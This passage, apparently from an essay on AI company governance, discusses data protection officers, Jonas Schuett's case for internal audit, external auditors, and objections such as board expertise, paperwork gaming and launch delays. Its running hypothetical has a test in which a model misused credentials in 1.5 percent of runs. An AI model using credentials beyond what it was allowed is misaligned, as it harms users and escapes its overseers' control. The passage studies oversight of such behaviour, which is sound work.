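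European privacy law is stricter still. Companies that process personal data on a large scale often need a data protection officer, who reports to the highest level of management. Nobody may tell the officer how to do the job or dismiss them for doing it. Some AI companies already have an employee with most of the protection Dana would want, but that person's job is to protect personal data.

These rules show that specifying a reporting line is feasible, but not that it works. The best evidence from banks is based on a handful of reporting lines, and Credit Suisse's risk staff backed down over Archegos even though they were independent.

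### Schuett's case for internal audit

Jonas Schuett has made the fullest case for bringing these arrangements to AI developers. In his 2022 article, he argued that the three lines model would help a company find risks that nobody was managing, make its precautions more effective and let directors oversee management better. At Dana's company, for example, the research team might assume that the security team checks for stray passwords, while the security team assumes that researchers clean up their own tests. The company needs someone responsible for noticing that neither team is checking.

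Schuett's 2023 article focused on internal audit. He argued that developers especially need it because dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly and go unnoticed, and because a company may struggle to prevent harm once it has released the model. Internal auditors could inform the board, find precautions that don't work, and be a contact for whistleblowers. Schuett thought developers should start with what other industries already do, though he accepted that this might not be enough.

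An internal auditor would check whether findings like Dana's reach the person who approves launches, perhaps by comparing the test logs with the summary that person received. The auditor wouldn't repeat her test. If Dana's manager had cut the three runs from the summary, the auditor could discover this, but probably months after the launch. The whistleblower role is more useful before a launch, because Dana could phone someone inside the company who reports to the board.

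The accord's external auditor is a poor substitute for an internal auditor, who is present all year and can investigate rumours. An outside firm may visit for a few weeks and examine what its contract covers.

### Objections

More reports to the board won't help much if directors can't judge what they read. "The model misused credentials in 1.5 percent of runs" may sound minor to a director whose career was in retail. But if the tests resembled ordinary use and customers gave the model a million tasks a day, that rate would mean 15,000 incidents daily. Nokia's top managers had similar trouble judging software. A board can recruit an expert, as OpenAI did with the machine-learning professor Zico Kolter, or pay for independent advice. But if a committee has only one expert, the other members may have to take that person's word too.

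Audits can also change what people write. An auditor can easily check that staff logged every finding, that a manager signed each one and that the committee received a report on time. Dana's company could do all of this and still launch a dangerous model. Its staff might learn to write findings that are easy to close, such as "credential handling reviewed, no further action". Desai worries that developers will press assessors to soften their conclusions, and wants reports to state what the assessors left out. That would help readers of the report, but it wouldn't stop a company from treating the paperwork as the goal. The paperwork still has some value. Credit Suisse's limits and committee minutes didn't prevent its Archegos losses, but investigators could use them to establish who knew what.

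Developers' most practical complaint is delay. If the risk team, an outside auditor and the board committee each took two weeks to consider Dana's finding, one after another, the launch would slip by three weeks. Outside reviews can take much longer, as METR's did at Anthropic. But internal auditors needn't approve each launch. They can examine the process once or twice a year while launches continue, which is closer to what Schuett has in mind. Any delay would come from giving someone the right to block a release, which the accord doesn't do.

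Urgent work does not have to wait for a committee either. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing suspicious activity would deal with a stolen password faster than a report to the board would.
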